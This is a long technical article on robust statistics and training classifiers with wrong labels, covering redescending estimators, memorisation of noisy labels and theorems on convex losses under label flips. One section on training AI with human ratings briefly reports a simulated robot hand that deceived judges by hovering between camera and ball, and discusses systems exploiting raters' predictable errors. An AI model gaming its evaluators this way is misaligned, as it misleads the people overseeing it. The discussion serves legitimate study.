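*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies the influence curve, which is essentially the derivative of an estimate with respect to the data. It measures how far the estimate moves when a small amount of data is added at a given value. For estimators of this type, the influence curve has the same shape as the push function. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) describes Tukey's version for actual samples, which adds one invented observation and measures how far the estimate moves. The table shows the results of doing this with the ten observations.

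| Eleventh observation | Mean | Huber, threshold 1 | Tukey, cut-off 5, started at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 94.5 | 0.83 | 0 |

Only the moderately distant value moves Tukey's estimate, and it moves Huber's as far as the value at 1,000 does.

Hampel argued that an observation's push on the estimate should go to zero gradually. One version of Hampel's function rises until the observation is 2.5 median deviations from the estimate, stays level until 4.5 and then falls in a straight line to zero at 9.5. (The median deviation is the median distance of the observations from their own median.) Hampel thought this combined the advantages of limiting the influence of outliers and of rejecting them, and wanted the computer program to list the rejected values separately. Hampel also said that these methods do not apply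 to finding the average income in a population, because the few enormous incomes are real and belong in the calculation.

### Breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest share of arbitrary values that can move an estimate any distance from the truth. For the mean it is effectively zero, since one value is enough. It is one half for the median and Huber's estimate. According to Klooster and Nielsen, it is generally lower for redescending estimates.

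How far the tolerable share of bad values falls below 50% depends on the cut-off and the data. For Tukey's rule with a cut-off of six median deviations, Mizera (1994), in *On Consistent M-Estimators*, derives a worst case of about 42% and cites a numerical result by Huber of at least 49% in typical samples. The condition in Klooster and Nielsen requires about 53% good values if the good values are normally distributed, the cut-off has its usual value of 4.685 standard deviations and the user knows the standard deviation.

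Underestimating the spread does much more harm than overestimating it. Klooster and Nielsen simulated 1,000 values, 40% of them bad, and varied the assumed spread. When it was less than about 0.55 of the true spread, Tukey's estimate settled on the bad values. This is another case of lock-in. With a narrow cut-off, the rule ignores most of the good values as well, and the bad ones, which lie close together, become the best available group.

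The monotone rules do better if judged only by breakdown point, but bad values that all lie on one side still bias them. The next table shows the average error of each estimator in simulations by Klooster and Nielsen with 100 values, 20 of them bad. The good values have a true centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bad values are all clustered together, either 3 units or 1 unit above the largest good value.

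| Estimator | 3 units above, spread known | 3 units above, spread estimated | 1 unit above, spread known | 1 unit above, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huber | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tukey | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Tukey's rule removes almost all the error when the bad values are far away and the user knows the spread. When the bad values are closer and the user has to estimate the spread from the contaminated data, it does no better than Huber's rule and worse than the median. Its error shrinks slowly with more data, and in the last column it is still 0.39 with 6,400 values.

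A different method, least trimmed squares, did best in these simulations, with an error of at most 0.004 in the table's four settings. It finds the subset of a given size whose values lie closest together and averages only those. The user has to supply or estimate the number of good values, which Klooster and Nielsen think is easier than estimating the spread.

Huber considered it as foolish to insist on a breakdown point near 50% without thinking as to use a procedure with one below 5%.

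### When more data does not settle the answer

Multiple solutions can be a problem in large samples as well as in samples of ten. *On Inconsistent M-Estimators* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1982) shows that if the loss is not convex and the data have several peaks, the estimate may fail to converge however many observations there are. Mizera explains that in the paper's examples, the data are symmetric around 0, with the highest peak there and smaller ones on both sides, but the total loss has two equally deep minima, one on each side of 0. As the sample grows, the estimate keeps jumping between them and never approaches 0.

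Mizera also shows that it matters how steeply the push falls. At least half of the observations lie within one median deviation of the true centre, where the push rises with distance, and these hold the estimate in place. The others may all lie where the push falls most steeply, and these drive the estimate away. If the steepest fall is steeper than the rise at zero, then for some symmetric dataset the true centre is not a local minimum of the total loss, whatever the cut-off.

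The push in Tukey's rule falls at most 0.8 times as steeply as it rises at zero, so it passes this test. Hampel's function with the corners given above falls half as steeply as it rises and passes more easily. The oldest known redescending rule, which Smith proposed in the nineteenth century, falls twice as steeply as it rises and fails. Huber similarly complained that Tukey's rule is "redescending too steeply in the flanks", and suspected that it became more popular than Hampel's only because its formula looks nicer.

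Passing the test only guarantees that the true centre is a local minimum. Mizera finds that Tukey's rule needs a cut-off of more than about 5.4 median deviations to have a single solution for every symmetric distribution. The usual cut-off, about 6.9 for normal data, is large enough. The rule also has a single solution if the data have only one peak, even when they are not symmetric. Wrong labels are a less favourable case, because the labels of a repeated input always fall into separate groups, one for each class.

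### A robust start, then a redescending step

Statisticians solved the problem of multiple solutions by being careful about where the redescending rule starts. The standard procedure is the MM-estimate, which Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, introduced for fitting a line or a plane to data. It has three stages:

1. Compute a first fit that can withstand up to half of the data being bad, even if it uses the good data inefficiently.
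2. Estimate the spread of the errors from the distances to that first fit.
3. Starting from the first fit, apply a redescending rule with a cut-off based on that spread.

The final estimate keeps the breakdown point of one half and is nearly as precise as ordinary least squares when the errors are normal.

The first stage matters because the result of Tukey's rule can depend on where it starts. If the four mistakes among the ten observations are at 20 instead of 10, the mean is 8. When Tukey's rule with a cut-off of 5 starts from the mean, every observation is beyond the cut-off. All the pushes are therefore zero, and the estimate stays at 8, where there are no data. If the rule starts from the median, which is 0, or from Huber's estimate, which is still 0.67, it ends at 0.

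The same sequence works for the repeated picture of a chicken. With 20% wrong labels, cross-entropy brings p to 0.8 from 0.05 or any other starting point. The wrong labels then have an error of 0.8 and the right ones an error of 0.2. If training now drops every error above 0.75, only the right labels remain and p rises to 1. If training had used this cut-off from the start, at p = 0.05, p would have fallen to 0. The cut-off must suit the share of wrong labels. With 40% wrong labels, p settles at 0.6 under cross-entropy, the wrong labels have an error of 0.6, and a cut-off of 0.75 changes nothing. Switching to absolute error instead would bring p to 1 for any share of wrong labels below one half.

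Research on training with wrong labels has made less use of robust statistics than one might expect. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) describes two literatures that have grown apart. Researchers in robotics and computer vision mostly build on robust estimators from statistics, while researchers in deep learning mostly look for losses whose best solution stays the same when labels are wrong. The two kinds of loss have a common form. If r is the cross-entropy loss of an example, absolute error is 1 − exp(−r), which levels off for large r just as Tukey's loss does for distant measurements. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p, the probability the model assigns to the supplied label.

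Talak and colleagues use this form in an algorithm that alternates between training on a weighted loss and recomputing the weights. They prove that a robust loss enlarges the region of starting points from which training can reach the solution it would have found without outliers. The starting point still matters in their analysis, as it does in Yohai's procedure.

Deep networks complicate the first stage. In the chicken example, cross-entropy provides a good start because the right and wrong labels belong to the same input, so the prediction must be a compromise between them. In most datasets each input appears once, with one label, and a large network that trains for long enough can fit the wrong labels individually. The errors on the mislabelled examples then become small, and a redescending rule that starts from that point will treat those examples as well fitted.

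## How networks come to memorise wrong labels

In the example of the repeated chicken picture, right and wrong labels push the same prediction in different directions, and training ends where their effects balance. When each picture appears only once, no other copy counteracts a wrong label.

Suppose a network could change its output for one picture without affecting any other, and that this picture shows a chicken but is labelled "dog". Cross-entropy pushes the dog logit up by the prediction error, so it stops only when the error is zero and the network gives "dog" a probability of 1. A monotone rule still favours the majority label for an input, but this picture has only one label, so the network learns the wrong one.

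Most redescending rules only slow the memorisation of wrong labels, because they still make a small update when the error is large. A wrong label stays unlearned only if the rule ignores every error above a cut-off and the label's error starts above that cut-off.

### Networks that fit random labels

A real network uses the same parameters for every input, so it cannot adjust one output in isolation. To test how close it can come to doing so, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks with the same settings as for the true labels. Random labels are unrelated to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one.

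| Network (no regularisation) | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

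All four networks memorised nearly all the random labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Training took a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels in a thousand classes, without any tuning for the task. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

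"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. The smallest network in the paper's table of CIFAR-10 results has more than ten times as many.

Large networks can fit random labels, which is still a problem for theories of learning. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out, this means their good performance can't be explained by training only reaching simple functions, because a method limited to simple functions could not have fitted random labels.

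### Shared patterns come first

A small model shows why a network that can memorise its whole training set does so gradually. Suppose the training set contains 100 different pictures of chickens, 80 labelled "chicken" and 20 labelled "dog". For each picture, the network's score for "chicken" over "dog" is the sum of two weights. One is shared by all the pictures and represents what chickens have in common. The other is specific to that picture and represents its pose and background. All the weights start at zero, and the network is trained with cross-entropy.

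At the start every error is 0.5. Every picture pushes on the shared weight, and the pushes add up to 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30 towards "chicken". Each picture's own weight gets a push of only 0.5. The shared weight therefore moves sixty times as fast, and it soon brings the probability of "chicken" to 0.8 for all 100 pictures, including the 20 with the wrong label. There it almost stops, because the push from the 80 correctly labelled pictures (80 × 0.2) equals the opposite push from the 20 mislabelled ones (20 × 0.8).

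The individual weights keep moving. The error is now 0.2 on each right label and 0.8 on each wrong one, so a mislabelled picture pushes its own weight four times as hard as a correctly labelled one. The network eventually classifies the 20 mislabelled pictures as dogs, but this takes about thirty times as long as the shared weight took to raise the probability of "chicken" from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Moment in training | Error on right labels | Error on wrong labels | Probability of "chicken" for a new chicken picture |
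|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared weight has settled | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mislabelled pictures are about to flip | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Much later | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

In this model, memorising wrong labels does not harm predictions on new pictures, because the individual weights do not overlap. In a real network they do, so fitting a wrong label on one picture also changes the predictions for similar pictures.

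In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels on 20% to 80% of the examples. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before accuracy on the training set became high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Over the same period, the boundaries between the classes became much more intricate, as measured by how many pictures had a differently classified point very close by.

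In another experiment they trained a network a hundred times, each time from a new random start and for one pass through the data. With the true labels, the network got many pictures right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. With random labels, how often the network got a picture right varied much less between pictures, as one would expect if it has to learn each one separately.

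Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual kinds did not reliably prevent memorisation, but Arpit and colleagues found that some kinds slow it down a great deal. The most effective was dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Suitable settings reduced the network's fit to random labels with hardly any loss of accuracy on real ones.

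Arpit and colleagues' results on network size were less clear. With noisy data on MNIST, larger networks did better on held-out images. They suspected that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the rest of the data, as in the chicken model. They saw no such benefit with random labels on CIFAR-10.

Researchers still disagree about where networks store memorised labels. According to *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), some evidence points to the last layers and other evidence to neurons scattered throughout the network. Another study concluded that the final classifying layer is not involved in memorisation.

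### A theorem for a linear classifier

The same sequence occurs even in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, as Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. Their data consist of n points in d dimensions. One class is scattered around a centre v and the other around −v, and the best boundary lies halfway between the centres. With probability Δ, a coin toss replaces a point's true label, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels is wrong. They train the classifier by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

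The theorem needs a large n and d, a scatter per dimension below a limit that depends on Δ, and a ratio d/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. With 1,000 points and Δ = 0.4, for example, about 200 labels are wrong and d must lie between 800 and 1,000. Under these conditions, with a probability that approaches one as n and d grow, training goes through these stages:

1. In the early steps, the weights move towards v. The correlation between each step and v is at least 1/6, whereas a random direction in so many dimensions would have a correlation of almost zero. By the end of this stage, the classifier assigns more than 99.99% of the mislabelled points to their true class, up from about half.
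2. During the same steps, the errors on the correctly labelled points shrink and the errors on the mislabelled points grow.
3. If training continues for long enough, the classifier fits every label, including all the wrong ones.

At the start of training, all the errors are about equal, so the gradient is close to a plain average of the examples, each added or subtracted according to its label. Most labels are right, so this average points towards v, which explains the early progress.

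The last stage depends on counting. When there are almost as many dimensions as points, a flat boundary can separate nearly any assignment of labels. Liu and colleagues showed that the chance that no boundary fits the labels is at most twice the chance that n − d or fewer labels are wrong. In the example with d = 900, n − d is 100 and the expected number of wrong labels is 200, so a failure to fit practically never happens. This part of the argument does not involve the update function, so a classifier trained with another monotone rule would have just as much capacity to memorise.

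The theorem does not cover how well the classifier does on new points after it has memorised the labels. It also assumes that the mistakes are random, so they have no pattern for the classifier to learn in the early steps.

### Stopping early, or holding on to early predictions

The simplest way to use the early phase is to stop training when it ends. In practice, this means tracking accuracy on held-out examples and keeping the version of the network that scores highest. The held-out labels can contain random mistakes, since these lower every version's score without changing which one scores highest. With ten classes and 20% random flips, a network that is right 90% of the time scores about 72%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 64%. But if the held-out labels contain the same systematic confusions as the training labels, a network that has learned those confusions will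 score higher.

Early stopping ends training before the network memorises the wrong labels, but it also prevents the network from learning some unusual pictures that are labelled correctly. The patterns shared across pictures help little with one that resembles no other, so the network has to learn it individually, as it does a mislabelled one.

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of the early phase and continue training. Their method, early-learning regularisation, stores for each example a running average t of the probabilities that the network has given it so far. It then adds a term to cross-entropy:

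loss = cross-entropy + λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Here ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum over classes of the current probability times its stored average. The extra term falls as p and t agree more closely, so minimising it pushes the network towards its earlier predictions. The weight of this term is λ.

Suppose a chicken is labelled "dog", the network currently gives "chicken" a probability of 0.8, and the stored average is 0.9. Cross-entropy pushes the chicken logit down by 0.80, and the extra term pushes it up by 0.49 times λ. With λ = 1, the net downward push shrinks to 0.31. With λ = 3, it becomes an upward push of 0.68, away from the supplied label. Keren and colleagues ruled out this reversal with their sign condition.

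The extra term also strengthens the push from correctly labelled examples. If a chicken is labelled "chicken" and both the current probability and the stored average for that label are 0.95, cross-entropy alone gives a push of 0.05. Adding the term with λ = 1 raises it to 0.50. Correctly labelled examples therefore keep contributing after the network has learned them, at the stage when mislabelled examples would dominate training under plain cross-entropy.

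No update function U(e) can do this, because the method gives two examples with the same error different updates if the network's past predictions for them differ. The method depends on those predictions being right. If the network has always taken a correctly labelled chicken for a dog, the extra term acts as it would for a wrong label and preserves the mistake, which is another form of lock-in.

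The following table gives test accuracies, in per cent, for the method and for plain cross-entropy. The networks are of the same type within each dataset.

| Training data | Cross-entropy | Early-learning regularisation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random flips | 81.9 | 89.2 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random flips | 53.8 | 73.9 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent flips | 80.1 | 90.1 | 10.0 |
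| CIFAR-100, 40% random flips | 48.2 | 68.3 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent flips | 42.7 | 73.3 | 30.5 |
| Clothing1M, about 38.5% real mistakes | 69.1 | 72.9 | 3.8 |

### A hundred random labels for every sure one

Zhang and colleagues found that test error rises steadily with the share of random labels, yet in other experiments networks tolerated them remarkably well. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) explained most of the difference in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. In earlier experiments, every random label replaced a correct one, so more noise also meant fewer correctly labelled examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correctly labelled examples and added α randomly labelled ones for each.

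| Dataset | Random labels per sure label | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% accuracy |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% of true classes among the network's top five guesses |

A random label on MNIST is right one time in ten. With α = 100 random labels for each clean one, about 11 labels in 101 are right and each wrong class has about 10, so the right label is still slightly more common than any other.

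The added examples were mostly the same pictures again with new random labels, which is close to the case of one repeated input. The most common label for a single picture would usually be wrong, though, because among a hundred random draws one of the nine wrong classes will normally come up more often than the right one. The network can find the right class only by pooling the evidence from many pictures of the same digit. Rolnick and colleagues also tested whether the repetition mattered, using a subset of MNIST with 2,500 labels known to be correct, and got essentially the same accuracy when they gave the random labels to new pictures.

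The proposed explanation for this tolerance of wrong labels is that their effects cancel out. Under cross-entropy, labels spread evenly over all the classes push the network, on average, towards equal probabilities, while the few extra correct labels all push towards the right class. Random labels therefore weaken the signal without changing its direction, provided each step averages over enough examples. Larger batches (the groups of examples averaged at each step) did help, as did lower learning rates.

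Robustness of this kind needs a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 examples known to be correctly labelled when each came with 10 randomly labelled ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50, so the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for unlimited data in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Under symmetric noise, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy with no special measures if the noise probability is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is a noise probability of 90%, just below which the correct label is still slightly more common than any other.

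Rolnick and colleagues then tested uneven noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. They gradually concentrated the noise on particular wrong classes until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy hardly changed until the two were almost equally common, then dropped to around 50%. They did not test cases where a wrong label was more common than the right one.

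### Flipped labels and real mistakes

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned the wrong labels at random. Real labelling mistakes have causes, and examples mislabelled for the same reason can share a pattern. In Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping websites, the labels come from the text around each picture. If sellers regularly describe one kind of jacket as a coat, many examples will share that error, and a network will learn it in the early phase along with the true patterns. Early stopping cannot remove it, and early-learning regularisation would preserve it.

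In the table of Liu and colleagues' results, the gain on Clothing1M is much smaller than any of the gains on artificial noise, although its estimated share of wrong labels is similar to the 40% in several other rows. Their most elaborate version, which adds a second network among other additions, reached 74.8% accuracy, a gain of 5.7 points. Part of the difference may be unrelated to the noise, since the networks for Clothing1M were pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison is still a reason to discount large gains on randomly flipped labels when the aim is to clean up real data.

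Rolnick and colleagues found that wrong labels biased towards easily confused classes, as real mistakes often are, did slightly less damage than wrong labels biased towards arbitrary classes. They also added pictures to CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which have no right label because they show other things. These did about half as much harm as mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself, and pictures of pure static did almost none. Real datasets also contain pictures that fit none of their classes, including some in ImageNet.

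### Random noise or systematic error

People have also cited this research in a dispute about whether powerful AI systems can be trained safely on human judgements. Developers often train language models on human ratings of the models' answers, and raters make mistakes. In *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Zack Davis has an optimist named Simplicia argue with a pessimist named Doomimir. Simplicia cites the MNIST result with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased ratings should cause a catastrophe instead of a small loss of performance if networks tolerate that much noise.

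The dialogue ends before Doomimir answers the question. A commenter gave what they considered the standard reply, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings will learn the errors too, because the best prediction of what a rater will approve includes the rater's mistakes. The discussion below the dialogue gives examples. If raters share a false belief, they will reward the false answer. If they have no time to check citations, they will reward an answer with invented ones.

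The MNIST experiment supports Simplicia only where the right answer remains the most common label. It did not cover questions where all the raters share a false belief and every label is therefore wrong. If anything, its results with uneven noise suggest that the model would do badly on them, since accuracy fell sharply as soon as a wrong label became as common as the right one. Training with cross-entropy or another monotone rule leads the model to the majority label, and a redescending rule helps only if the model already has the right answer.

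Accuracy also understates how much a network learns about its raters. If raters label 20% of 1s as 7s, a network trained with cross-entropy will tend to give "7" a probability of about 0.2 for a picture of a 1. It still ranks "1" highest, so its accuracy does not change, but it has learned how often the raters make this mistake.

Simplicia reasonably argues that a network that sees correct ratings on most questions might extend what it learns there to the questions that raters get wrong, just as the networks in these experiments classified mislabelled pictures correctly early in training. Whether this happens depends on whether the truth or the raters' systematic errors are easier to learn. Experiments with randomly flipped labels cannot test this, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

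Yudkowsky's argument also concerns a system that searches for whatever gets the highest rating. Test accuracy averages over all inputs, so a few predictable errors barely lower it, but a system that searches for high ratings may seek out the inputs that cause those errors. A commenter cites a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that human judges thought it had grasped the ball. Simplicia replies that this system learned from ratings alone, whereas language models first learn from vast amounts of text and change only a little when developers train them on ratings.

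## Theorems on random label flips

A large network can fit each wrong label separately, but a linear classifier usually cannot, because it uses the same few weights for every input. A wrong label on one input therefore changes its predictions for others. Theorists have worked out how much harm this can do, and their best-known result concerns monotone update functions.

### Convex losses and monotone updates

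Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. A linear classifier multiplies an input x by a weight vector w, which gives the score s = w·x, and predicts +1 when the score is positive. If the label is y, the margin is m = ys, which is positive when the prediction agrees with the label. For a loss φ(m), one training step adds this to the weights:

learning rate × [−φ′(m)] × y x

The bracketed term is the push on the score, and the input x is the sensitivity of the score to the weights. For cross-entropy, φ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), and the push is the prediction error e = 1/(1 + exp(m)).

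A loss φ of the margin is convex if its slope φ′ never decreases as the margin grows. The push is −φ′, so under a convex loss the push never decreases as the margin shrinks, which is to say as the error grows. A loss of the margin is therefore convex exactly when its update function is monotone.

When the loss is convex and the score is linear, the total loss is convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If training produces a bad classifier, the classifier that minimizes the loss is itself bad.

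### Four points that defeat every convex potential

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) studies boosting, which builds a classifier by adding up simple ones, each chosen to correct the mistakes of the sum so far. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, does badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that its exponential loss gives enormous weight to examples with very negative margins, and other researchers had proposed losses that give these examples less weight.

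Long and Servedio proved that no loss in a broad class, the "convex potentials", is robust to random label flips. These losses are convex, have a continuous slope, never increase, have a negative slope at zero and approach zero as the margin grows. Cross-entropy and the exponential loss both qualify. For any convex potential and any flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a dataset of four points that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but minimising the loss on it with randomly flipped labels gives a classifier that gets two of the four wrong.

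All four points have the true label +1, and γ is a small positive number:

| Point | Copies | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Puller | 1 | (γ, 5γ) |
| Penalisers | 2 | (γ, −γ) |

The weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly. The classifier has no constant term, so it cannot simply answer +1 to everything.

With cross-entropy, a flip rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, the average push on a point's score is 0.9 minus the probability that the classifier gives to +1. This push is zero when the probability is 0.9, which means a score of 2.2. The weights (220, 0) give the puller and the penalisers this score, but they give the large-margin point a score of 220. Its flipped copies have an error of almost 1 and its correct copies an error of almost 0, so its average push on the first weight is −0.1. The other points' average push is zero, so the first weight falls.

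The first weight settles at about 2.3, where the large-margin point has a probability of 0.91. The other three points now have scores close to zero and still push hard. Their scores can only be raised by changing the second weight, which has no effect on the large-margin point. At the start, the puller pushes this weight up by 5 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.020, and the two penalisers push it down by 2 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.008. The weight rises to about 18.8, which turns the boundary so far that the penalisers end up on the wrong side.

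| | Weights (220, 0) | Weights (2.3, 18.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of +1, large-margin point | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Probability of +1, puller | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Probability of +1, penalisers | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Average cross-entropy, noisy labels | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| Share of noisy labels the classifier gets wrong | 10% | 50% |

The last two rows rank the two classifiers differently. Counting mistakes easily picks the better one. This works for symmetric flips at any rate η < 1/2, because a classifier with true error rate r disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)r of the noisy labels, which increases with r. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves that, for linear classifiers, directly minimising the count needs a number of examples that grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with clean labels, that is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 25 times as many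 at 40%. The noisy labels still contain the information needed to pick the better classifier, but a convex loss can be lower for the worse one because it adds up the sizes of errors instead of counting them.

### The harm comes through the input

In the earlier case of one repeated picture, every monotone rule ended on the side of the majority label. Here, too, most labels for each point are right. The difference is that the four points share two weights and have inputs of very different lengths. Changing one thing at a time shows which part matters:

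| Change to the example | Resulting weights | Probability of +1, penalisers |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% flips on every point) | (2.3, 18.8) | 0.46 |
| Flips on the large-margin point only | (2.4, 24.6) | 0.44 |
| Flips on the other three points only | (220, 0) | 0.90 |
| Flips on every point, large-margin point moved to (0.01, 0) | (220, 0) | 0.90 |

Flipping labels on the large-margin point alone is enough to cause the failure, but not when that point is about as close to the origin as the others. The failure is due to leverage, which no upper bound on U(e) controls.

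The theorem covers every flip rate because Long and Servedio choose γ after the loss and the flip rate. With cross-entropy and these points, flipping 10% of the labels makes the classifier fail only if 1/γ is more than about 18. The threshold rises to about 120 at 1% flips and about 1,200 at 0.1%. So for any one dataset of this kind, the classifier still works if the flip rate is low enough. Long and Servedio say that their result does not rule out methods that tolerate noise up to a limit that depends on γ.

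They also ruled out two standard remedies. Boosting adjusts one weight at a time, so they rotated the points until the bad solution lay along a single axis. The algorithm then reaches that solution in its first round, so stopping early does not help. The second remedy, a limit on the sum of the absolute weights that is fixed in advance, fails on a different dataset.

In a less contrived experiment, Long and Servedio used 4,000 examples with 21 yes-or-no features, where a simple majority vote of the features always gives the right class. They flipped 10% of the labels and ran three boosting methods for 100 rounds each. Averaged over 100 such datasets, training error was 33% for AdaBoost and 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. MadaBoost, whose update rule is flatter because its loss is linear for negative margins, did slightly better at 27%.

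### Pushing equally at every error

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson looked for a convex loss that is not a convex potential. Their unhinged loss, φ(m) = 1 − m, qualifies because it becomes negative and keeps falling as the margin m grows. The size of its derivative, its push, is 1 whatever the error, so the push is monotone only in the sense that it never decreases as the error grows.

The proof that it survives symmetric flips takes one line. If an example with true label +1 has the score s, its average loss over the flips is

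(1 − η)(1 − s) + η(1 + s) = 1 − (1 − 2η)s

Random flips only reduce the slope of the unhinged loss, from 1 to 0.8 at 10% flips and 0.2 at 40%, so the best classifier within any limit on the weights stays the same. The argument works for any loss where φ(m) + φ(−m) is constant. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that the unhinged loss is the only convex one, apart from shifts and changes of scale. If φ is convex, this condition makes a constant minus φ convex too, so φ must be a straight line.

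The best weights under the unhinged loss are a multiple of the average of y x over the data. On Long and Servedio's four points this average is proportional to (1 + 3γ, 3γ), which gives the penalisers a positive score for every γ. In a test on these points with γ = 1/2 and 40% flips, the unhinged loss made no mistakes, while the hinge loss, which gives no update once the margin reaches 1, had an average error of 42%. Results on real data were mixed. On the iris dataset with 40% flips, the unhinged loss had an error of 13% and the hinge loss 35%, but on another dataset without flips, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% and the hinge loss 5%.

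Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, explained how such a gap can arise. Robustness in this sense means only that the classifier is no worse with flips than without them. They gave a dataset without any wrong labels, with all points labelled +1:

- a quarter of the data at (1, 0)
- a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)), which is almost (0, 1)
- half at (γ, −2γ)

The weights (1, 0) again classify everything correctly. With γ = 0.05, the average input is (0.29, 0.20), which gives the third point a score of 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ −0.006. Training with the unhinged loss therefore misclassifies half of the data. The first two points are already classified correctly by a wide margin, but they affect the weights as strongly as the misclassified point does. Under cross-entropy their effect would shrink, and training would end with every point correct.

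Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that squared error on the margin, (1 − m)², also gives the same linear classifier with and without symmetric flips. It has the same weakness, though, because on Long and Servedio's original four points with γ = 0.05, the weights that minimise it are about (1.1, 2.1) even with clean labels, and they misclassify the penalisers.

The same trade-off appears when users penalise large weights. A strong penalty on the squared length of w keeps all scores near zero, where any smooth convex potential is nearly a straight line. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that the classifier then approaches the one produced by the unhinged loss, so it tolerates flips but treats correctly classified and misclassified examples alike.

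### The part played by the linear model

Dozens of papers cited the 2010 theorem as proof that convex losses fail under label noise, usually without mentioning that it concerns linear classifiers. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) objected to this usual reading in *What killed the Convex Booster?* They built a boosting algorithm that can train several kinds of model on the same convex losses. On the four points, it failed with linear classifiers but reached the best possible prediction with decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whatever the flip rate.

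The tree succeeds at once because it starts by predicting the overall share of positive labels, 1 − η, for every input. This works because all four points have the same true label. Van Rooyen and colleagues had already noted that adding a constant term makes the linear classifier succeed here too. If each point also has a mirror image at −x with the label −1, the best constant term is zero by symmetry and the linear classifier fails as before, but a tree can still split the data at x₁ = 0 and get every point right. Long and Servedio's experiment with 21 features has this mirrored form.

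Long and Servedio themselves pointed out in 2010 that some boosting methods tolerate random flips by sorting the data into separate bins. Once a model can treat regions of the input separately, leverage no longer matters, and each region behaves like the example of the repeated picture, where a monotone rule finds the majority label. But each region then needs enough labels for a reliable majority. Mansour and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that the training data cover every possible input.

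Another response was to give up convexity. Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover Yoav Freund's BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex loss. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in support of this algorithm.

### Gradient clipping

The harm in the four-point example comes from one point's long input. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a threshold, therefore looks like a natural defence.

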